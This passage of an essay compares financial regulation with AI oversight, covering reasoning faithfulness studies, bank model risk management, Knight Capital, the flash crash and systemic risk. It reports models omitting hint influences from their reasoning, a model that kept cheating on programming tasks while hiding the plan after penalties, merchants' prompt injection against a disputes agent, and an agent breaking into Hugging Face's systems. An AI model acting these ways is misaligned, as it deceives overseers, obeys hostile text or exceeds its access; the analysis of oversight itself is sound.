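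In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in six artificial settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

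Planted hints are artificial, and newer models have replaced both of these. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked models to compare two things, for example whether one was larger than the other, and then repeated the question with the two swapped. Some models tended to say yes both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

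The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. It seldom contradicted itself on ordinary questions, but when an outside influence changed its answer, its reasoning usually didn't mention that influence. The second result is more worrying for adverse action notices, which are supposed to reveal such influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study that rewrote loan applications, found several influences that models' reasoning didn't mention across lending, hiring and university admissions, including the formality of the writing. A lender that copied such a model's reasoning into its letters could omit a factor that affected the decision.

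Developers find a model's written reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called monitoring this reasoning a promising but fragile way to oversee models. They warned that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published that December, was fairly encouraging and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Earlier that year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued that reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Approving or refusing a loan is probably not that hard, so the reasoning may reveal less about credit decisions.

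A monitor also has to meet a lower standard than a notice, because it can be valuable if it catches most attempts to cheat, whereas a notice must give each refused borrower the right reason for her refusal. Pressure to produce acceptable reasons can also backfire. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for revealing plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but no longer showed the plan in its reasoning. A lender that fine-tuned a model until its explanations satisfied the compliance department might likewise get acceptable explanations that hide the real reasons for its decisions.

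### Asking the deployer for reasons

A supporter of transfer can reply that the law requires the lender, not the model, to explain a decision. No one can read a loan officer's mind either, and people also give reasons that aren't their real ones. When a person makes the decision, the CFPB requires reasons that relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed, not an account of the officer's thoughts.

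This reply is strong if the bank limits what the model does. Suppose a language model reads payslips and bank statements to fill in the four factors on the scorecard, and the scorecard's points then determine the decision. The bank can still use the points to explain the decision truthfully, even if nobody understands the language model. The model may misread a payslip, but the applicant can challenge the figure, and a clerk can check it against the document.

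It is much weaker if the model recommends refusal and an officer signs. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the CFPB already requires the reasons to come from the part of the process the applicant failed. By the same logic, if the model screened her out, the bank would have to find the reasons in the model's part of the process. The SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion for Europe, since officers who accept nearly every recommendation are drawing strongly on the model's output. But the CJEU was able to close the loophole in that case by placing the duty on SCHUFA, which knew its own factors and weights. The developer of a language model has no such list of factors and weights for a loan file it has never seen, so moving the duty from the bank to the developer might put it on a company that can't explain the decision either.

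The bank could instead find reasons by experiment, changing one fact in the application and running the model again to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. This avoids relying on the model's own explanation, and it produces the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case. But it is laborious, because a scorecard has four things to vary, while an application written in ordinary prose has hundreds, including its tone and spelling. The bank will find only the influences it thinks to test, and it must repeat each test many times if the model's answers vary between runs. A bank can reduce the problem by giving the model a short list of permitted facts in a fixed format, though the model then does little that a conventional model could not.

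Neither approach helps much when an AI agent works alone for weeks. If a small business lost its credit line after an agent had exchanged messages with suppliers, revised a forecast and moved money between accounts, the decision might depend on dozens of earlier choices. The bank should keep a log of every action, but knowing the order of events would not reveal which of them led to the decision.

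## How banks check their models

A log of an agent's actions is useful only if somebody competent examines it. Banks have an established practice for examining the systems they rely on, called model risk management. Staff list the bank's models, test them, have people who did not build them look for faults, and monitor them for as long as they are in use. Most of these steps are checks on how an organisation behaves, so they seem promising for AI developers too.

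### From inventory to monitoring

The Federal Reserve and two other American agencies describe the practice in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they issued in April 2026. The loan model that estimates the chance of default from an application illustrates the practice.

The bank starts by entering the model in an inventory, with enough detail for reviewers to judge its risk. The inventory also lets them check whether several models share the same data or the same mistaken assumption. The bank then decides how closely to review each model, based on how much business relies on its output and what the output is for. A model that sets every customer's credit limit needs a thorough review. For a model that forecasts how many envelopes a branch will use, the bank may do little more than list it and check occasionally that it isn't being used for something more important.

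Development should begin with a statement of purpose, such as "to estimate the chance that a mortgage applicant will default within a year". Developers can use it to decide which records to collect and which test to run. It also helps reveal when a model is being misused. If the bank later uses the same formula to price credit cards, the evidence that the formula works still comes from mortgages. The agencies advise banks to do new analysis before extending a model in this way.

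Validators, the people who check the model, then examine its conceptual soundness by asking why the developers chose these inputs, these years of data and this kind of formula. If all the training loans date from a time of rising house prices, for example, the model has learned almost nothing about borrowers who owe more than their house is worth. When a model is too complicated for anyone to assess its theory directly, the agencies accept substitutes, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model.

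The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened, usually through back-testing. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but in an urgent case it may start early if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely. Monitoring continues after validation because products, customers and markets change. If the model's performance declines, the bank can rebuild the model or apply an overlay, a manual correction such as adding half a percentage point to every estimate.

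Throughout, the agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. These experts need the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. Even a skilled validator may keep quiet about a fault if their bonus depends on the lending department.

Many banks buy models from vendors, who often keep the code and data secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand roughly how such a model works and to check its results. The back-test is particularly helpful because it doesn't require the code.

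### A back-test

Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 loans a 2 per cent chance of default within a year. The bank should expect 200 defaults, but a year later it counts 300.

Even a perfect model would rarely hit 200 exactly. If each borrower's default is independent of the others, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

The 100 extra defaults are therefore about seven standard deviations. If the 2 per cent estimate were right, a result this bad would occur less than once in a billion years of lending, so the validators can reject the estimate without knowing anything about how the model works.

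The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a recession or a factory closure can make many borrowers default together. If the outcomes of any two loans have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation for *n* loans with default probability *p* becomes

√(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

Even a correlation of 0.01 between defaults increases the standard deviation across 10,000 loans from 14 to about 141. At that correlation, learning of one borrower's default would raise the estimate for another only from 2 per cent to about 3. The 100 extra defaults then amount to less than one standard deviation, so a bad year could produce the same count even if the model is good. To tell whether the model is at fault, the validators have to look at other years, or at whether the extra defaults cluster in one region or one type of loan.

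A model can also predict the total number of defaults correctly but misjudge the risk of particular loans. Suppose the model had predicted a default rate of 1 per cent for half of the loans and 3 per cent for the other half, and each half produced 100 defaults. The total is 200, as predicted, but the half rated safer defaulted at twice the predicted rate, so the bank has been charging those borrowers too little interest.

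So even back-testing a model calls for judgement. But the bank can check a number the model produced in advance against an event the bank doesn't control.

### An agent that settles disputes

Now suppose the bank uses an AI agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes that a hotel charged her for a room she had cancelled. The agent reads her messages, asks the hotel for its evidence, decides whether to refund her and writes to both sides. The bank can collect 10,000 of these cases as easily as 10,000 loans, but it is not obvious what would count as a default.

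One way banks could measure an agent's errors is to count reversals, cases where a customer complains and a member of staff overturns the agent's decision. Reversals are easy to count, but the count misses customers who gave up, and customers who received refunds they weren't owed are unlikely to complain. Letters that discouraged customers from complaining would also improve the agent's score.

The bank could instead have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the agent's answers. If they disagree with the agent in 20 cases out of 400, its error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take two points. This is much better evidence, though it measures agreement with staff who would sometimes disagree with each other. A back-test would compare the error rate with a prediction, but the agent made none, so the bank has to choose a standard, perhaps the error rate of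 the people who used to do the job. A sample of this size can also miss rare, serious errors. If the agent revealed one customer's details to another in none of the 400 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75 per cent, or 75 cases in every 10,000.

Breaches of the agent's limits are easier to count. The bank might allow refunds up to $500 and forbid the agent from changing an address or accepting legal liability. Software can check every action against these rules, so the bank doesn't need to take a sample or get a second opinion. But an agent could wrongly refuse every customer without breaching any of its limits.

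The independence problem is also worse than it was for the loans. All 10,000 disputes go through the same system, so one edit to the prompt can cause the same mistake in thousands of them. Prompt injection, in which a dishonest merchant hides instructions to the agent in submitted documents, can do the same. If the vendor updates the underlying model, the bank's last sample may also be out of date.

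### The American guidance from 2011 to 2026

The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, replaced a document from April 2011 that the Fed calls SR 11-7. The Fed had developed SR 11-7 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). All three agencies issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC withdrew its separate 1997 advice on credit-scoring models the same day.

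The new guidance is looser. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it defines "model" more narrowly and that the agencies expect it to be less relevant to banks with under $30 billion in assets. It is also not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. This is a limited change, because the OCC's rules already bar its examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. A footnote to SR 26-2 also preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so they could still act against a bank that kept lending on a model after a seven-standard-deviation failure.

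The third footnote has attracted more attention. It excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say banks should rely on their general risk management to choose controls for such systems. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning.

This exclusion depends on the technology a system uses rather than the task it performs. The agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. The disputes agent produces letters and refunds, so it might have fallen outside that definition anyway. But the footnote also excludes a language model that scores loans, even though such a model does produce an estimate and the bank could back-test it just like the old formula.

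The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, but it does not seem to have appeared. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request that the FDIC published by itself, which is about examinations of banks' information technology. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has also called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

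In October, before the answers were in, two people told Reuters that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they set on AI agents, whether they could audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

The OCC then issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, with a framework for examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). The framework has 16 components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It sets no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the wording is permissive and often describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

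Its central idea is that controls should grow with the harm an agent could do, however simple or advanced the technology. The OCC's example is that a basic rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Such an agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2, whose definition excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it.

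Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does by itself. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. According to Legal 500, real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, and messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative are in Tier 2.

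The disputes agent would probably belong in Tier 2 because of the letters it writes, and perhaps in Tier 1 if it could also pay refunds on its own. The bank might lower the risk without changing the model by having a clerk approve each refund, provided the clerk actually examined each one.

### A poor fit or a new yardstick

One reading of this history is that regulators found the old method unsuitable for generative AI. They excluded the technology in April, which Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, took as a signal that it moves too fast for definitive guidance. American Banker complained in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) that bankers were left to sort out many of the concerns about agents. By September, state attorneys general were pressing Congress to move in the opposite direction from the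 federal agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The OCC's own framework lends this reading some support. Steptoe notes that the OCC acknowledges that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt or a vendor's update changes the system's behaviour.

On the other reading, regulators kept the principles and changed what banks measure. Harker (2026) takes a similar view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. The OCC presents its framework as a supplement to existing model risk management and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A comparison of the loan model with the disputes agent shows that the framework keeps most of the old steps.

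| Step | Loan model | Disputes agent under the OCC's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model and its uses | Each use, with its owner, provider and permissions |
| Purpose | What the model estimates, and for whom | What the agent may do, and when it must stop and ask a person |
| Testing | Loans kept out of the training, and later loans | Hostile inputs, invented facts, different answers to similar prompts |
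| Outcomes | Predicted against actual defaults | Actions outside the approved purpose, and errors that reach customers |
| Monitoring | Changes in borrowers and default rates | Changes in the agent's behaviour, with a way to stop it |
| Vendors | Design and performance | Also notice of changes, and a view of what the vendor's agents do |

The purpose statement has changed the most. For the loan model, it mainly guides the choice of data and tests. For an agent, Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests stating the boundaries in testable terms and treating activity outside them as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. For example, an agent that pays a refund without authority has failed, even if the customer deserved the money. Examiners can then count boundary violations where it is hard to judge whether the agent's actions were correct.

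Banks also have to monitor agents for harmful actions. A conventional system usually stops or produces obvious nonsense when it breaks, but an agent can do harm while running normally in a technical sense, a danger identified in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The suggested safeguards don't require a forecast that the bank can check a year later. They include limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time and circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Nor is such a forecast needed to repair damage the agent has already done, which may involve finding every affected customer, working out each person's loss and having somebody independent confirm that the bank has put things right.

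The second reading fits every row better than the first, except the row on outcomes. Banks can list, limit, test and challenge agents much as they do models, but counting breaches does not show whether an agent settles disputes correctly. The new method has no replacement for the old check on outcomes, so banks will have to rely on samples and human judgement.

The April exclusion is also too weak as evidence to support the first reading. The same document relaxed the treatment of ordinary models, and the OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". An agency with that aim might have left out a new technology even if it thought the old method would work. The November framework does not prove that the adapted method works either, because it is too new to have a record of catching failures.

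### Effective challenge at AI developers

Effective challenge requires people who can find faults in a company's work and make the company respond. This is possible even for general-purpose models, which developers cannot back-test against a single outcome. The practical questions for developers are how independent those people are, how much they can see and what happens when they object.

The people who challenge a bank's models are often its employees, independent of the people who built the model but not of the bank. But they can usually see the code and data of the bank's own models, and a well-run bank gives them the authority to hold a model back. Government examiners, who don't work for the bank, can step in if this arrangement fails. An outside auditor of an AI developer is more independent of the company but has no automatic access and no authority inside it.

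Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so developers can no longer choose to go unexamined. This is a real advance on voluntary testing. Whether an audit amounts to effective challenge depends on its terms. An auditor who can experiment on a model will learn more than one who reads the company's account of its own experiments. An auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, like the validator whose bonus depends on lending. If a damning report leads only to a published summary, the auditor can influence the developer only by embarrassing it.

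California's registry of auditors addresses who is fit to do this work. Few people can competently test the largest models, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. A registry can help if it screens for skill and conflicts of interest. But it cannot make developers let auditors in or act on their findings, so it needs to be paired with an audit requirement.

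Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). On paper this comes close to the banks' arrangement, because a board committee can overrule managers who want to release a model. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. SR 26-2 is unenforceable too, but the agencies that issued it can punish a bank for unsafe practices. A developer that broke the accord would face no supervisor with that power over its whole business.

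Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that evaluators from outside organisations should work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop, talk to staff who are worried about it and notice if someone quietly dropped a test. An auditor who visits once a year would probably miss all of these. But embedded evaluators find it harder to stay independent, because they share an office with the people they review and stay only as long as the company allows. Bank examiners also spend long periods inside the largest banks, but they answer to a government agency and the bank cannot remove them.

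The evaluators' power is the least certain part. A bank's validator can object to one use of a model, and the bank can stop that use while keeping the model for others. At an AI developer, a similar objection might delay a product on which the company has spent heavily, before anyone has shown that it harms a particular customer. Under a voluntary pledge, the managers whose plans the evaluator has challenged would still make the final decision, and there is no government review before release to support the evaluator.

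Examiners hold a bank responsible for the AI it buys, so the bank has a reason to demand information from the developer. The National Law Review (2026) suggests contracts with audit rights, notice of significant changes and a clear allocation of liability. A large bank might get these terms from a small software vendor, but it would have less leverage over the developer of a leading model. A separate National Law Review (2026) article warns that a bank can depend on a developer it has never dealt with, because many vendors build their products on another company's model.

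Federal policy may weaken this pressure further. The agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which they believe banks applied too broadly. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the new version would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternative suppliers. Only a handful of companies build the largest models, so a bank could often argue that it has few alternatives to the suppliers it finds hardest to check.

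## Trading algorithms and market-wide failure

Validation and monitoring give a bank's staff time to find a fault and act on it. In share trading, software can lose a firm's money before anyone works out what is wrong. Several firms' systems can also combine to cause a market-wide failure, even when each works as its owner intended. Market regulators have had to find controls for both dangers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

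Knight Capital was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software installation error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

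The software was a router that took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to track when it had traded enough shares to fill the original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

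In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders when it should have.

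From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Power Peg then handled 212 customer orders and kept trading after filling each one. In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order and about 1,500 per second.

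Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started running there too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

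This was rule-based software, not machine learning, and a programmer who read the code on the eighth server could have predicted what it would do. The case is therefore no evidence about faults that come from training. It is relevant here because the software acted faster than people could respond. Those watching could see that something was wrong but still needed 45 minutes to stop it. A fault in a language model might be even harder to diagnose, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. A safeguard that depends on diagnosing the fault in time would probably work worse for such a system, but one that stops the orders without a diagnosis should work just as well.

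### Limits, pauses and cancelled trades

The SEC already required safeguards of the second sort under its market access rule, adopted in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must block any order that would take it or a customer over a preset financial limit. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Software must make these checks before the order is sent, unless people handle the trade entirely by hand. The broker must keep control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

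Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any system that could stop an order. The final position was $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales. If it had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

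Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, a trading desk had mistakenly used data from a disaster drill in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones. An AI developer could make the same mistake by patching each harmful behaviour that testers report without asking why its own tests missed it.

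Circuit breakers work at the level of the market. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. Single stocks have price bands. For a large company whose shares have averaged $25 over the last five minutes, the bands are usually 5 per cent either side, at $23.75 and $26.25. If the price reaches a band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. These pauses are routine. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 in 2025, up from 8,787 the year before.

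A circuit breaker responds to prices and does not identify which firm is making a mistake. On the morning of Knight's failure, the S&P 500 fell by little more than 4 points before recovering, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt. The breakers for single stocks did help. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said they had stopped trading in some of the affected shares, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012). But they did more to protect other investors from extreme prices than to protect Knight from its own mistake.

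Exchanges can also cancel trades at prices that are clearly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reported that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks that morning but cancelled trades in only six, and only at prices 30 per cent or more away from the opening price. Knight had to bear the losses on the rest. Even a market with a complete record of its transactions reverses few of them, and for good reason. The people on the other side of Knight's trades had mostly done nothing wrong, and firms become reluctant to trade if they cannot tell which trades will stand.

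These controls also have to be extended when trading expands. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays. The rules on cancelling trades will apply at night, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026). But in May the LULD Plan Operating Committee reported that the price bands for single stocks still covered only 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and that it was working on bands for overnight trading.

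### The flash crash

A limit on each firm would probably have saved Knight, but it would have helped much less on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces much of the official account by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

At 2:32 that afternoon, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about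 200 more than they sold.

This made the selling program sell faster, because it treated volume as a sign of demand. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, but this time the sale took 20 minutes.

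The futures exchange's automatic breaker stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. In the market for individual shares, though, many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which gave staff time to check for errors when prices moved sharply. Many of these pauses were triggered at about the same time, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder prices, and shares in sound companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the worst of the crash.

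The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the firms' pauses worked as designed. Stricter checks on each firm's pause would not have removed the danger, because a pause that is sensible for one firm is dangerous when most buyers pause together. The five-second halt helped because it stopped everyone in that market. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for single stocks that applied across all US exchanges at once.

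### Many banks, one model

Supervisors call this danger systemic risk, meaning risk to the whole financial system from firms that are linked or similar. Even a mediocre model could pose this risk if every bank relied on it, whereas the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities.

Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one bank has a fault is about 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. Now suppose all ten use the same model and any fault affects them all. The chance that at least one bank has a fault falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that all ten do rises to 1 per cent. An examiner who examines only one bank would find a 1 per cent risk in both cases.

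In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, presented a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. It examined two vulnerabilities that FSB (2025) lists: how concentrated the suppliers were and how easily firms could replace them. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking the risks of AI, and that scarce data made dependence on suppliers and correlated market behaviour particularly hard to monitor. In November 2025 Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, told a seminar in Helsinki that AI adoption was "not yet transformational" and that existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities.

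A year later, in October 2026, the Khaleej Times reported that euro-zone supervisors were asking banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One unnamed source said significant gaps remained at some firms. The European Central Bank had given lenders until the end of the month to plan for cyberattacks that use AI, and the International Monetary Fund warned against complacency about a major attack.

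There is less evidence about how similar AI traders would behave together. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated two trading agents crowding into similar positions. The risk that both would suffer large losses together rose from 39.2 to 79.3 per cent. All the data were synthetic, so the result illustrates how crowding can work but doesn't estimate how likely it is in real markets. Better evidence comes from August 2007, before language models, when one or more large funds had to sell quickly and the falling prices hurt other funds whose only connection with them was a similar strategy. Aldridge and Krawciw also describe simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to keep profits high at other investors' expense without communicating or being told to cooperate. Firms' agents could therefore behave alike even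 if they use different models.

The danger extends beyond trading. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a hearing that AI agents searching for risk could start a bank run, according to FedScoop. If thousands of households let agents manage their savings, and those agents all read the same worrying news, each might move its owner's money within the hour. Every transfer would be lawful and within the agent's authority, but a sound bank could still run out of cash.

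### Treating developers like systemic banks

Regulators have three main tools for limiting systemic risk in banking. They designate the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others and supervise them more strictly. They run stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. And they require capital buffers, extra shareholder money that can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

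The tools work together. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 billion, of which $92 billion is borrowed, mostly from depositors, and $8 billion is its shareholders' capital. The regulator describes a recession in which house prices fall by a quarter. Judging by its records, the bank would lose $5 billion on its loans, leaving $3 billion of capital. If the regulator wants at least $4 billion left after the crisis, the bank must raise another $1 billion of capital or lend less before a recession begins.

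Designation would be the easiest of these to apply to the few developers of general models. A supervisor could ask how many banks depend on a developer, for which functions, and how long they would need to switch to another. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them. The main obstacle is the data shortage the FSB described, since a bank may not know which model its suppliers use.

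Supervisors could also use stress scenarios. They could ask banks to operate for a weekend without a particular model. To prepare for a faulty update, a bank could run a thousand old cases through an altered version of the model and count the decisions that change. It would be much harder to test how thousands of agents from different firms would react to one another in a panic. Banks can estimate loan losses from decades of defaults, but they have no comparable record of how agents behave in a crisis.

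Bank capital requirements have no close counterpart in the governance of general-purpose AI. A developer could hold a reserve or buy insurance to compensate people its model harms, which would help where money can repair the harm. But money would not keep a bank's payments running on the day the model failed. For that, the bank needs a tested substitute, staff who can still do the work, or a separate copy of its systems. According to the Khaleej Times, British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider such a copy, with recovery systems entirely independent of the main ones. These systems are expensive and the banks pay for them, whereas a capital requirement for developers would make the companies that create the dependence pay.

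Substitutes can fail together as well. If 60 per cent of banks use one model, 30 per cent use another, and everyone in the first group plans to switch to the second in an emergency, the second developer's traffic from banks would triple overnight, which could overload it. Each bank's plan might look sound to its examiner, because only someone who could see all the plans would notice the problem. This is a good argument for supervising the developers as well as the banks.

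### Agents without an exchange

Pre-trade limits are among the most promising tools to apply to general-purpose AI because they work even if no one understands the system they restrain. A broker's software can reject an order for ten million shares whether it came from a person, a forgotten function or a language model. The $500 limit on the disputes agent's refunds works the same way if a separate program enforces it. The OCC's suggested circuit breakers for agents apply the same idea. These controls carry over well as long as every consequential action passes through one checkpoint that the agent cannot change or bypass.

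An exchange controls which orders reach its market. Only members can send orders, and the exchange can stop trading or, within limits, undo trades. Each order arrives in a standard form with a price and a quantity, so software can add up a firm's exposure in dollars. An AI agent on the open internet, by contrast, might send emails, publish code, open accounts and rent computers from different companies within an hour. No single company sees all of this activity, and there is no common unit in which to set a limit. A cap on the number of emails, for example, could block a harmless newsletter sent to a thousand people but allow a single email that reveals a patient's diagnosis.

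A supporter of applying financial regulation to general-purpose AI could answer that regulators created the checks on access to exchanges and could create similar checks elsewhere. Some brokers used to let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first, until the SEC's market access rule ended the practice. Governments could require banks, cloud companies and other services to check who is responsible for an agent and to limit what it can do. This would probably work for payments, where licensed firms already handle most transactions. It is less convincing for email or software, which anyone can send or publish without a licensed intermediary. An agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026, also doesn't use the authorised route where these checks would apply.

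Late detection is also more harmful outside a market. Exchanges could cancel the flash crash's worst trades that evening because they had a record of each one and the authority to reverse it. Nobody can make strangers forget a leaked medical record or be sure of deleting every copy of a malicious program, so limits have to stop such leaks and releases beforehand.

The developer's servers are the closest thing to a general gate. If a model runs only there, the developer can limit how fast its agents act or shut them all down. Shutting them down would also cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch those off.

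## Two hospital algorithms that failed outside checks

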